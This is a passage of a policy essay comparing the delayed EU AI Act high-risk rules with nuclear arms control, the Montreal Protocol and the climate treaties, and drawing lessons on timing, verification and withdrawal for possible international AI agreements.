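The high-risk duties were set to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and policing, now have until 2 December 2027, and systems built into products such as lifts and medical devices have until 2 August 2028.

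The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. It does not explain why they were late, but the Act's division of labour is probably much of the reason. Standards organisations work by consensus, and they had little established practice on this subject to write down. Each of the 27 governments had to choose its authorities, give them legal powers and find specialists whom AI companies also wanted to hire. According to VinciWorks' *AI regulation in Europe*, most countries missed an earlier deadline, and Finland became the first with fully working enforcement on 1 January 2026. By then the Commission had proposed the postponement, which gave the others less reason to hurry. In August 2026, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency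 requirements* (2026) was still reminding governments to designate their authorities and fund them properly.

There is a good case that the postponement was a sensible correction. Without standards, small companies would have had to pay lawyers to help them guess what the law required, and many countries had no authority ready to check compliance. The omnibus also left the enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models on schedule. It banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and it gave the AI Office sole responsibility for more AI systems, including many built by the same company as the underlying model. Parliament and the Council made an important improvement to the Commission's proposal by setting fixed dates. The Commission had tied the new dates to the readiness of standards, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*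 explains. That would have given companies a reason to delay the standards they help to write.

Others see a retreat under pressure. Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) describes demands from industry and member states for deregulation in the name of "simplification", and pressure from trade negotiations. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. Under the omnibus, the Act also no longer applies directly to machinery. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* says this change followed lobbying by the German chancellor. The Commission must still add equivalent requirements to the separate law on machinery by August 2028. Support in Parliament fell from 569 votes for the opening position in March 2026 to 423 for the final text in June, when 174 members abstained.

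The missing standards are enough to explain a delay, but they do not explain the machinery exemption, where political pressure probably did matter. The delay will also have effects beyond its 16 months, because a high-risk system lawfully on sale before the new date can generally stay on sale without meeting the new duties, as long as its design does not change. Each month of delay therefore lets more systems avoid those duties, and a company could rush out a product in November 2027 to do the same. If the standards are ready by then and governments still ask for more time, political pressure will look like a much stronger explanation.

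### Many parties and a lot of detail

Krehbiel's model explains whether a legislature can change a law, but not how long the change takes. By that model, the AI Act should have been easy to pass, since nearly everyone with a vote preferred it to no law. It took 39 months because 27 governments and a Parliament of many parties had to work out, clause by clause, what the law would say.

The omnibus helps to separate the delay caused by having many parties from the delay caused by legislating in detail. The same institutions passed it under the same voting rules in about eight months. Negotiators had far fewer questions to settle, and the high-risk duties would have taken effect on a set date if the talks had failed. Industry also wanted the omnibus, and postponing a duty is easier than imposing one. This suggests that 27 governments can legislate about as fast as California did with SB 53 when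 the subject is narrow and the deadline is fixed. A short law on frontier models alone might have been ready sooner than the AI Act, although France, Germany and Italy might also have found it easier to block if it wasn't part of a larger bargain.

The number of parties mattered more in the building stage. The AI Office, a single body, was understaffed but ready to start enforcing on the planned day. The parts of the Act that needed 27 sets of national authorities and a long list of standards fell behind by a year or more. If the deadline is the end of 2027, Europe's frontier regulator is about 17 months early and its high-risk rules will have only just begun to apply. But most of those rules address harms that are already occurring. Someone rejected by a biased hiring system on the day the Commission proposed the Act will have waited 79 months for them to apply.

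## Nuclear control between rivals, 1946 to 1970

Rivals that expect to fight one another find it much harder to build institutions together than the governments that wrote the AI Act, which share a court and do not expect to fight. The best-documented attempt by such rivals is the effort by the United States and the Soviet Union to control nuclear weapons. They failed in 1946, but by 1970 they had an international inspectorate, an emergency line between their capitals and two treaties open to every other country.

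### The plan of 1946

In January 1946, five months after American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission of twelve countries to propose ways of limiting atomic energy to peaceful uses. The United States, the only country with the bomb, needed a proposal. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked a board of consultants to draft one. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power authority, led the board, and its physicist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory. The board finished *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, ten weeks after the committee began.

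The consultants first tried to design a system of inspection, then gave up on it. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concluded that inspection could not be the main safeguard while each country ran its own atomic industry. Power stations and bombs use the same materials and many of the same plants, so inspectors would have to judge what a government meant to do with them. The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN, which would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant itself. Inspection would then be much easier, because any such plant in a government's hands would be illegal whatever its purpose.

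The Authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no government could gain much by seizing the ones on its own soil. If one tried, the consultants thought it would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, recounts how one consultant imagined the ruler of "Ruritania" throwing out the inspectors and then facing a conventional war before the first bomb was ready. The plan also relied on "denaturing", a treatment meant to make reactor fuel useless for weapons. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls this a speculative fix that history has not supported.

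President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. This mattered because the Senate would have to approve any treaty. But Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. He kept the Authority, left more of the mining and refining to private industry, and added punishments that no country could veto. He presented the result on 14 June in a speech available in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). Under the plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system of control was working.

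Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, he wanted a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require countries to destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six. His proposal kept the veto.

### Inspection, the veto and who would go first

Gromyko told the Commission in July that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. By autumn the Soviet position had softened. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on Stalin's files, which show that a scientific adviser warned in October that Moscow looked as if it opposed any checking. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But these bodies would have belonged to the Security Council's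 system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Stalin had also been running a crash programme to build a bomb since August 1945. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* reports that a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its policies without outside "interference or control".

Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy could not have solved the problem of inspection. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them what the Soviet Union had and where it was weak. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have satisfied American leaders without seeming to Soviet leaders to threaten their country's existence.

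The argument over the veto was more heated, and Baruch put most of his effort into it, but removing the veto was the least valuable part of his plan. He feared that a country could seize a plant and have a bomb within 12 months, while the Security Council was still debating what to do. The Soviet Union expected a majority of the UN to side with the United States, so it would not give up the veto, its one sure protection. The Americans had insisted on a veto themselves when they helped write the UN Charter, because they did not want other countries to order their troops into action. Acheson and the commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, pointed out that removing the veto would change very little, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided. Wu notes that in 1947 the Soviet Union offered to let the control body take some decisions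 by majority vote, and that the Americans did not explore the offer.

The order of the steps was a more serious obstacle. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium deposits near the start, while the United States kept its bombs until near the end. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. Wallace compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to play. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which Soviet officials could also read, had openly reassured Americans that a breakdown halfway through would leave the United States "in a favorable position".

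On 30 December the Commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946). The cable also shows Gromyko insisting that day that a ban on the weapons had to come first. A news account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* understated the dispute by calling the veto over punishments the only major disagreement. The Commission could only make recommendations, and the Soviet Union could block them in the Security Council. The talks went on without result until November 1949.

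### A plan that was ready in time

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, almost 49 months after Hiroshima. That was the deadline if the aim was to set up an international system before a second country had the weapon. The Americans had a detailed plan after seven months and a UN vote after less than 17, which left 32 months before the Soviet test. Recognition was almost immediate and drafting was very quick, but the decision lag never ended, because any draft that one government preferred to no treaty was unacceptable to the other. This is an example of what Krehbiel calls gridlock, here with two players who each held a veto.

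Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. They say that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. In their view, clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have produced an agreement. An agreement would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945, or two sides of equal military strength. They admit that historians know less about Soviet decisions than American ones, but Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his bomb.

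They also find some encouragement in the episode. A government with a monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon made it official policy to hand that weapon over, which would have sounded absurd in 1940. I am cautious about this, because an official risks little by supporting a radical plan that the other side is likely to reject.

American officials might have tried harder if they had expected their monopoly to be short. In 1944 two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. Lilienthal's consultants thought the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, believed the Soviet Union lacked good enough uranium. The Soviet Union caught up three and a half years after the consultants reported. Recent forecasts of AI have also underestimated the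 speed of progress.

### An agency that started small

By December 1953, the United States had lost its nuclear monopoly, and both it and the Soviet Union were testing much larger weapons. That month, in his *Atoms for Peace Speech* (Eisenhower, 1953), President Eisenhower proposed that governments give some of their uranium to a new agency, which would store it and distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity. He thought the plan's great advantage was that it could begin before the dispute over worldwide inspection was settled.

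Negotiators took nearly three years to agree on the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but they moved quickly once they had a text. According to an American memorandum at the National Security Archive, twelve governments, including the Soviet Union, held eighteen sessions between 27 February and 10 April 1956 and unanimously adopted a revised draft. A larger conference approved it that October, and the statute came into force on 29 July 1957. The agency took 44 months from the speech, two months longer than the hypothetical AI testing office.

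The International Atomic Energy Agency had very little to inspect at first. Its safeguards, the checks meant to show that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons, applied only to projects that the agency had supplied or that governments chose to submit. Its first safeguards rules, issued in 1961, covered only small reactors. The uranium bank never became what Eisenhower had described.

Sharing reactors also spread the skills and materials that a weapons programme needs. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. But this approach also produced an inspectorate with trained staff and working procedures, so there was no need to wait for a new agency when a treaty required inspections in 1970.

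### How safeguards work

Nuclear safeguards are mostly bookkeeping. Each plant declares how much nuclear material it holds and records everything that enters or leaves. Inspectors visit, read the records, weigh and measure samples, and put seals and cameras on material that nobody should move between visits. They then work out

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

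Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 80 kg. It should have 320 kg left. If the inspectors measure 317 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could make one bomb, so the inspectors would want an explanation but would not yet raise an alarm. The method works less well in large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg a year and can measure it only to within 1%, inspectors cannot tell from the books alone whether 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, has gone missing, so they also need the seals and cameras.

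This arithmetic covers only material that a government has declared. Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Part of it used electromagnetic separation, which the Americans had developed for the Hiroshima bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the inspectors did not routinely visit.

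The IAEA's board responded in 1997 with a model "additional protocol". Countries that sign one must declare much more of their nuclear industry and let inspectors into more places. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces for dust, which may contain traces of enriched uranium long after the equipment is gone. The protocol came six years after the discovery, and each country can still decline to sign. Lilienthal's consultants had warned in 1946 that a ban policed by inspectors would encourage secret evasion, and Iraq was a good example.

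### After the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for thirteen days the two governments came close to war. One long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took nearly twelve hours to reach Washington and be ready to read. The following June the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter line, the "hotline", which was working by the end of August 1963. The agreement didn't limit either side's weapons, and the only thing to verify was that the line worked, which operators tested every hour. An incident channel for AI between the United States and China would be similarly modest.

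The Limited Test Ban Treaty took even less time once the final talks began. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and had a text ten days later. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and it was in force by 10 October. But the three countries had been discussing a test ban since October 1958. Those talks had stalled over underground explosions, which are hard to tell from earthquakes at a distance. The United States wanted to make at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would allow two or three.

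The negotiators in Moscow solved this by leaving out underground tests. The treaty banned explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect without entering the other's territory. American aircraft had detected the first Soviet bomb this way in 1949, by picking up its debris. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did not stop the arms race. Both superpowers later conducted more tests underground than they had in total before 1963. France and China refused to sign.

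The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took longer to agree because it required more of more countries. In December 1961, the UN General Assembly unanimously endorsed an Irish proposal for such a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union then argued for years over American plans to share control of nuclear weapons with allies, which Moscow feared would give West Germany some control over their use. The two countries presented identical drafts in August 1967. Governments began signing the treaty on 1 July 1968, and it came into force on 5 March 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five countries that already had nuclear weapons promised to negotiate towards disarmament, though no inspector counts those five countries' warheads.

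| Measure | Counted from | Months to signature | Months to operation | What it could check at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Baruch's speech, June 1946 | Never signed | Never began | Nothing |
| IAEA | Eisenhower's speech, December 1953 | 35 | 44 | Projects the agency supplied or governments submitted |
| Hotline | End of the Cuban crisis, October 1962 | 8 | 10 | Only whether the line worked |
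| Limited Test Ban Treaty | First test-ban talks, October 1958 | 57 | 59 | Explosions above ground or under water, from a distance |
| NPT | UN resolution, December 1961 | 79 | 99 | Declared material in countries without the bomb |

The agreements reached quickly were the ones that did not require inspectors on a rival's territory. The superpowers accepted intrusive inspection mainly for other countries, so it is a weaker example of rivals checking each other than it seems.

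The NPT came far too late to prevent an arms race between the superpowers, but it may have come in time to keep the bomb from most other countries. The superpowers had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty probably deserves only part of the credit, since many governments relied on American or Soviet protection and so had less need for a bomb of their own.

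### Does the comparison hold for AI?

Writers on AI governance have drawn heavily on this history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Many discuss an "IAEA for AI", the kind of agency Chesterman has proposed, and most of those also stress the idea's limits. Critics object that AI is fast-changing software, that private companies develop it, and that governments disagree about how dangerous it is.

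Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when two technologies differ, because nuclear history provides a vocabulary for thinking about rivalry, offers examples of failed plans to avoid, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is fair, but it is a low standard, because an analogy that teaches something whether or not it fits can never be wrong. It is more useful to ask which parts of the nuclear record depended on conditions that AI lacks.

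Safeguards worked as well as they did because uranium and plutonium are physical, fairly scarce and easy to weigh. The nearest equivalent in AI is compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run models. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues argue chips are a good point of control because few companies make them. They also concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that someone who obtains a finished model can copy it. In addition, the computing power needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb has changed little since 1945. An inspectorate that counted chips would have to keep lowering its "significant quantity", and every change could reopen negotiations. Mauricio Baker, another author in the review, is more hopeful that hardware checks could reduce the problem to a size nuclear inspectors have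 handled before, if governments develop the methods early.

The second condition is that governments held the technology. Truman could offer to stop making bombs because his government made them. A president who promised China a limit on AI would first have to impose it on companies, and the fight over the FRONTIER Act shows how slow that can be. Private ownership therefore makes it harder for a government to know what it is promising. The government still has some power over the companies, since there are only a few frontier developers, and Anthropic obeyed the export-control order of June 2026 within hours.

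Secrecy also does little to delay rivals. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, and Hatz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who has studied the episode, expects a leading AI project to leak in the same way. Its rivals would then stay close behind, so anyone who planned to leave safety work until just before the breakthrough would have very little time for it.

Several authors in Hatz's review give Hiroshima too much credit when they say that AI has had no equivalent, no single event that convinced every government of the danger. The whole world knew what the bomb had done, but the Baruch Plan still failed, and Stalin responded by ordering a bomb of his own. The Cuban crisis had better results, probably because it frightened both leaders at once and their diplomats could draw on nearly five years of work on a test ban. A shock can shorten the last step of a negotiation, but it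 helps much less when there is nothing ready to sign. No AI incident so far has brought two rival governments as close to disaster as the Cuban crisis did.

Zaidi and Dafoe point out what may be the hardest difference between nuclear weapons and AI to get around. Once a country can survive a nuclear attack and strike back, more weapons add little to its security, because they cannot make its rival much more vulnerable. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having. Boudreaux and colleagues, as summarised by Hatz, argue that the NPT became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a common interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. If they are right, the leading AI powers may have little reason to accept limits while each still hopes to win. The Baruch Plan shows the risk of proposing limits from a position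 of strength, since a rival is unlikely to see a plan that locks in the other country's lead as fair.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have suggested that mutual vulnerability might still arise through "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power would deter the other from a dash for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage its data centres. But a government would have to know how close its rival was before it could decide when to act, and Stalin refused to give up that kind of information. In 1949 American aircraft found evidence of a Soviet test in the air over the Pacific, whereas METR needed eleven weeks inside a single company to estimate how fast that company's AI was improving.

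## The ozone and climate treaties

The ozone and climate treaties deal with unintended harm from ordinary products such as refrigerators and petrol, which might make them easier to agree on than limits on nuclear weapons that countries built to threaten each other. Governments did agree more easily on ozone, but they took much longer to agree on climate.

| Step | Ozone | Months since first treaty | Climate | Months since first treaty |
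|---|---|---|---|---|
| First treaty, without limits | March 1985 | 0 | May 1992 | 0 |
| Governments agree a treaty with limits | September 1987 | 30 | December 1997 | 67 |
| That treaty comes into force | January 1989 | 45 | February 2005 | 153 |
| The United States, China and India have all joined a treaty with limits or targets | June 1992 | 87 | October 2016 | 293 |

### From the first warning to Montreal

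In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper on chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. CFCs are so stable that they drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 molecules of ozone. With less ozone to absorb ultraviolet light, more people get skin cancer.

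The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to do research and share information but set no limits on CFCs. Eight weeks later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. NASA's satellites had measured the same loss, but its software had flagged the readings as possible errors.

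Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, 28 months after the British discovery but more than 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper. By the timing test, the treaty came too late to prevent the ozone hole but early enough to prevent much larger ozone losses over the rest of the world. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so scientists expect the hole to last until about 2066.

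Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, attribute the Montreal Protocol's success to clear scientific consensus, available substitutes and help for poorer countries. The consensus was weaker at the signing than this suggests. Scientists still disagreed about what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and negotiators deliberately set the hole aside. Aircraft flying through it in the month of the signing collected strong evidence against CFCs, which supported the stricter cuts that governments agreed to later.

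### How the Montreal Protocol works

Governments could sign the Montreal Protocol before the evidence was complete because the first step was modest. Richer countries had to freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level, cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and cut it by half from mid-1998. The treaty also scheduled regular scientific reviews, after which members could change the targets. In 1990 they agreed to stop using CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought that date forward to 1996.

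The amended text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) sets out how members can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers. Members must receive a proposal at least six months before the meeting that votes on it. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, as long as it includes most of the richer countries and most of the poorer ones voting. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after official notice. A stricter limit can therefore apply about a year after it is proposed, without a two-thirds vote in the US Senate to ratify it. Adding a new chemical is slower because each country has to ratify the amendment.

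Governments don't have to inspect millions of refrigerators. They count the chemicals at factories and borders, using

consumption = production + imports − exports.

A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 50 has used 70. The treaty weights each tonne by how much ozone the chemical destroys, so a country can decide which chemicals in a group to cut first.

Members also had to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. The original text, printed in East Germany's official gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), gave them a year after the treaty took effect to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members. Bans on exports to non-members followed, along with restrictions on products containing the chemicals. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by proving that it met the treaty's limits. *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) argues that by the early 1990s the treaty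 covered enough of the world economy to make staying out costly.

China and India still refused to join the Montreal Protocol on its 1987 terms. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, provided they used less than 0.3 kg of the controlled chemicals per person a year. China and India had more than 1.8 billion people, so at that limit they could have used over 540,000 tonnes a year, about half of what the world used in 1986. But they did not want to pay for new technology to fix a problem that richer countries had caused. In 1990 members created a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

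### Producers and substitutes

A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter. DuPont said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. *Lessons from Ozone* describes a more sudden change than this, in which DuPont argued for years that substitutes were technically impossible, then announced workable ones shortly after governments signed the protocol. Either version shows that the cost of a substitute depends partly on whether companies expect to need one. Large producers also had a reason to prefer a treaty, because it would force their competitors to switch too.

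The benefits were also unusually large. American officials estimated that preventing skin cancer deaths would by itself be worth far more to the United States than the cost of the cuts.

Some of the substitutes, called hydrofluorocarbons or HFCs, turned out to be greenhouse gases, and some warm the planet thousands of times more per molecule than carbon dioxide. In 2016 governments amended the protocol to control them too. Richer countries must cut their use to 15% of the starting level by 2036. The US Senate approved the amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with support from both parties. Polarisation did not stop the Senate from ratifying limits on greenhouse gases when American manufacturers had replacements for HFCs ready to sell and wanted the amendment to pass.

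### Why Kyoto failed in Washington

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992 also began without specific limits, and the US Senate approved it by 92 votes to 0, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 set emission targets only for richer countries.

Todd Stern, who worked on the Kyoto Protocol in the Clinton White House and later became President Obama's climate envoy, compares it with the Montreal Protocol in an interview, U.S.-China Dialogue Podcast's *Todd Stern* (2019). Montreal gave poorer countries similar duties that started ten years later, while Kyoto set no date for China or India to start. In the summer of 1997, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any treaty that exempted poorer countries from new commitments or would seriously harm the American economy. Bill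 Clinton signed Kyoto in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Stern thinks a Senate with 67 Democrats might well have approved it, although every Democrat who voted in 1997 had supported the resolution.

A ten-year delay might not have saved Kyoto. CFCs were a small part of the economy, whereas fossil fuels powered nearly all of it, and China would have been agreeing to limit its emissions during its fastest growth. Stern estimates that Kyoto covered only about 25% of the world's emissions.

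Governments met in Copenhagen in 2009 to negotiate a replacement for the Kyoto Protocol. Developing countries would not accept legally binding targets, and the United States would not accept them unless developing countries did, so the Danish hosts proposed political commitments instead. On the last day, Obama walked unannounced into a meeting of the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa, who agreed to let other countries review their emissions reports. Other governments objected to the deal, so the conference "took note" of it instead of adopting it. But later negotiations kept the idea that each country would make its own pledge and let others examine its progress.

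### The announcement of November 2014

The United States and China had each used the other as a reason to do less. According to Asia Society's *How U.S.-China Cooperation Spurred Global Momentum on Climate Change*, this had severely hindered the talks for most of 15 years. In 2013 the two governments started with an easier step, agreeing to use the Montreal Protocol against HFCs. Early the next year a member of Stern's team suggested that the two presidents announce their climate targets together. Stern doubted that China would want to, but it was open to the idea, and the two governments negotiated for about nine months without a leak.

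In the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014), President Obama said the United States intended to cut its emissions 26 to 28% below their 2005 level by 2025. President Xi Jinping said China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030 and aimed to get about 20% of its energy from non-fossil sources by then. The two countries produced more than a third of the world's greenhouse gases, so other governments could no longer say that the biggest emitters were doing nothing. The announcement also urged those governments to announce their own targets, preferably within a few months.

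The two presidents also agreed on wording about fairness, which had divided richer and poorer countries since 1992. They added "in light of different national circumstances" to the old principle that countries have different responsibilities. This allowed a country's duties to change as it grew richer. In the *U.S.-China Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change* (2015), issued that September, they supported stronger reporting and review, with flexibility for developing countries that needed it. Both ideas appeared in the Paris Agreement, which nearly 200 countries adopted on 12 December 2015, 13 months after the announcement.

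Georgetown University's *U.S.-China Dialogue on Climate Change Background Report* (2017) credits American and Chinese diplomacy with helping to bring about the Paris Agreement. That seems right, but the announcement was only part of the reason. Governments had already decided in 2013 that countries would choose their own contributions, and Stern told the U.S.-China Dialogue Podcast that his team was still wrestling with the Chinese two days before the Paris conference ended. The announcement helped most by settling early some of the arguments that had nearly wrecked the Copenhagen talks.

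### American exits and returns

The Paris Agreement requires each country to submit a new target every five years but does not legally require it to meet that target. Obama argued that the agreement therefore did not need the Senate's approval. This avoided the obstacle that had kept the United States out of the Kyoto Protocol, but it also meant that a later president could withdraw without the Senate's approval and face little legal objection.

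Donald Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, and the withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election that Joe Biden won. The country rejoined under Biden on 19 February 2021, according to Harvard EELP, a policy tracker. It was out for only 107 days, but its government had worked against the agreement's aims for more than three years. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on the day he returned to office in January 2025, and it took effect on 27 January 2026.

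That month he went further and ordered the government to leave 66 international bodies, in a memorandum printed in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). They include the UNFCCC itself and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science, but not the ozone treaties. According to the formal notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), the United States leaves the UNFCCC on 27 February 2027. No other country has announced that it wants to leave.

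The Democrats' victory in November 2026 does not change this, because Congress cannot rejoin for the president. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, said the results could "start paving the way", but she expects a return to climate leadership to require a Democratic administration in 2029, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). A country has to belong to the UNFCCC before it can join Paris, and lawyers disagree about how the United States could rejoin the UNFCCC. Jean Galbraith, a law professor, argues that the Senate's 1992 approval of the UNFCCC still counts. If so, a president who took office in January 2029 could return the country to the UNFCCC in 90 days and to Paris 30 days later. Joanna Depledge, who studies climate negotiations at Cambridge, thinks the Senate would have to vote again.

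The Senate approved the UNFCCC unanimously, but that has evidently not protected US membership. In 1979 the Supreme Court declined to decide whether a president can withdraw from a treaty on his own, and the mainstream legal view is that he can. Congress could pass a law forbidding this, as it has for NATO, though a president might challenge such a law as unconstitutional.

Depledge told Carbon Brief that climate cooperation would not collapse without the United States, but might have if the country had left ten years earlier. The remaining members have lost a government that normally paid about 22% of the UNFCCC's core budget and often brokered compromises. A hostile government can also do damage in bodies it still belongs to. In 2025 the Trump administration threatened countries with tariffs if they supported a plan to cut emissions from shipping, and the plan stalled. The UN now projects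 another 1.2°C of warming this century, and KSL's *US is a big reason for the world losing ground* reports that the United States shares much of the blame.

### Where AI is like ozone and where it is like climate

AI is more like ozone than climate change in its number of producers, since there are only a few frontier developers, while almost everyone burns fossil fuels. But most of the large CFC producers were in allied countries (the United States, western Europe and Japan), whereas the leading AI developers are in the United States and China. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. One way to track the number of producers is to count the companies within a year of the best model and the countries they are in. If the number of companies grows from a handful to dozens, AI will no longer resemble ozone in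 the way it now does most closely.

AI looks more like climate than ozone when it comes to substitutes. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold, but a company that has to use a weaker AI model gets less work done. Researchers can measure the effect of a proposed safeguard by building a model with and without it and comparing the two versions' cost and ability. If the safeguard costs little, developers may accept it as DuPont accepted new coolants. DuPont's record is also a reason to distrust the cost estimates that companies give before a rule exists. If safety means not building the most capable models, the cost is much closer to that of giving up coal in 1997. That cost could still fall. Solar power was far too expensive to replace coal when governments negotiated Kyoto, but it is now often cheaper.

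*Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) describes climate change as a slow crisis with a fairly clear scientific consensus and AI as a fast one with none. But consensus has not been enough for climate, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists agreed on what caused the ozone hole. A treaty may need a narrower agreement on how to measure the danger. For ozone, governments accepted tonnes of CFCs weighted by how much ozone they destroy. Researchers could test whether such agreement is possible for AI by giving the same model to American, Chinese and British evaluators and checking whether they agree that it has crossed a danger threshold. The UN's new scientific panel on AI could compare the results.

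An AI treaty could most directly borrow Montreal's method of adjusting terms without a new treaty. Finke assumes a limit on the computing power used to train a model and recommends that, after a fixed period, a new organisation set the conditions for relaxing it. The limit might need tightening before then, because the computing power needed for a given ability falls. If the amount needed halves every year, a limit that takes a year to change will be twice as loose as intended by the time the change applies. Governments could avoid this by making the limit fall automatically each year unless members vote otherwise, much as the CFC targets fell on fixed dates. It would be harder to persuade the United States or China to let other countries outvote them on AI than on coolants, because much more is at stake.

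The Montreal Protocol's trade limits would be harder to copy for AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal by Trager and others for an international body that would certify whether countries meet AI standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Montreal's restrictions worked because the largest markets had joined the treaty before most of the restrictions began. If the United States or China stayed outside an AI treaty, members would have to cut themselves off from a large part of the industry, and many would probably refuse.

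The ozone treaties and the Paris Agreement both let a country leave on a year's notice. No country has left the ozone treaties, presumably because its companies would lose trade and gain very little. Finke recommends only four months' notice for an AI treaty, since a company has already built a frontier data centre in about that time, and members would need to respond if an outsider started to catch up. That is a sensible precaution against outsiders, but it would also let a new American president who gave notice on 20 January take the country out of the treaty by 20 May.

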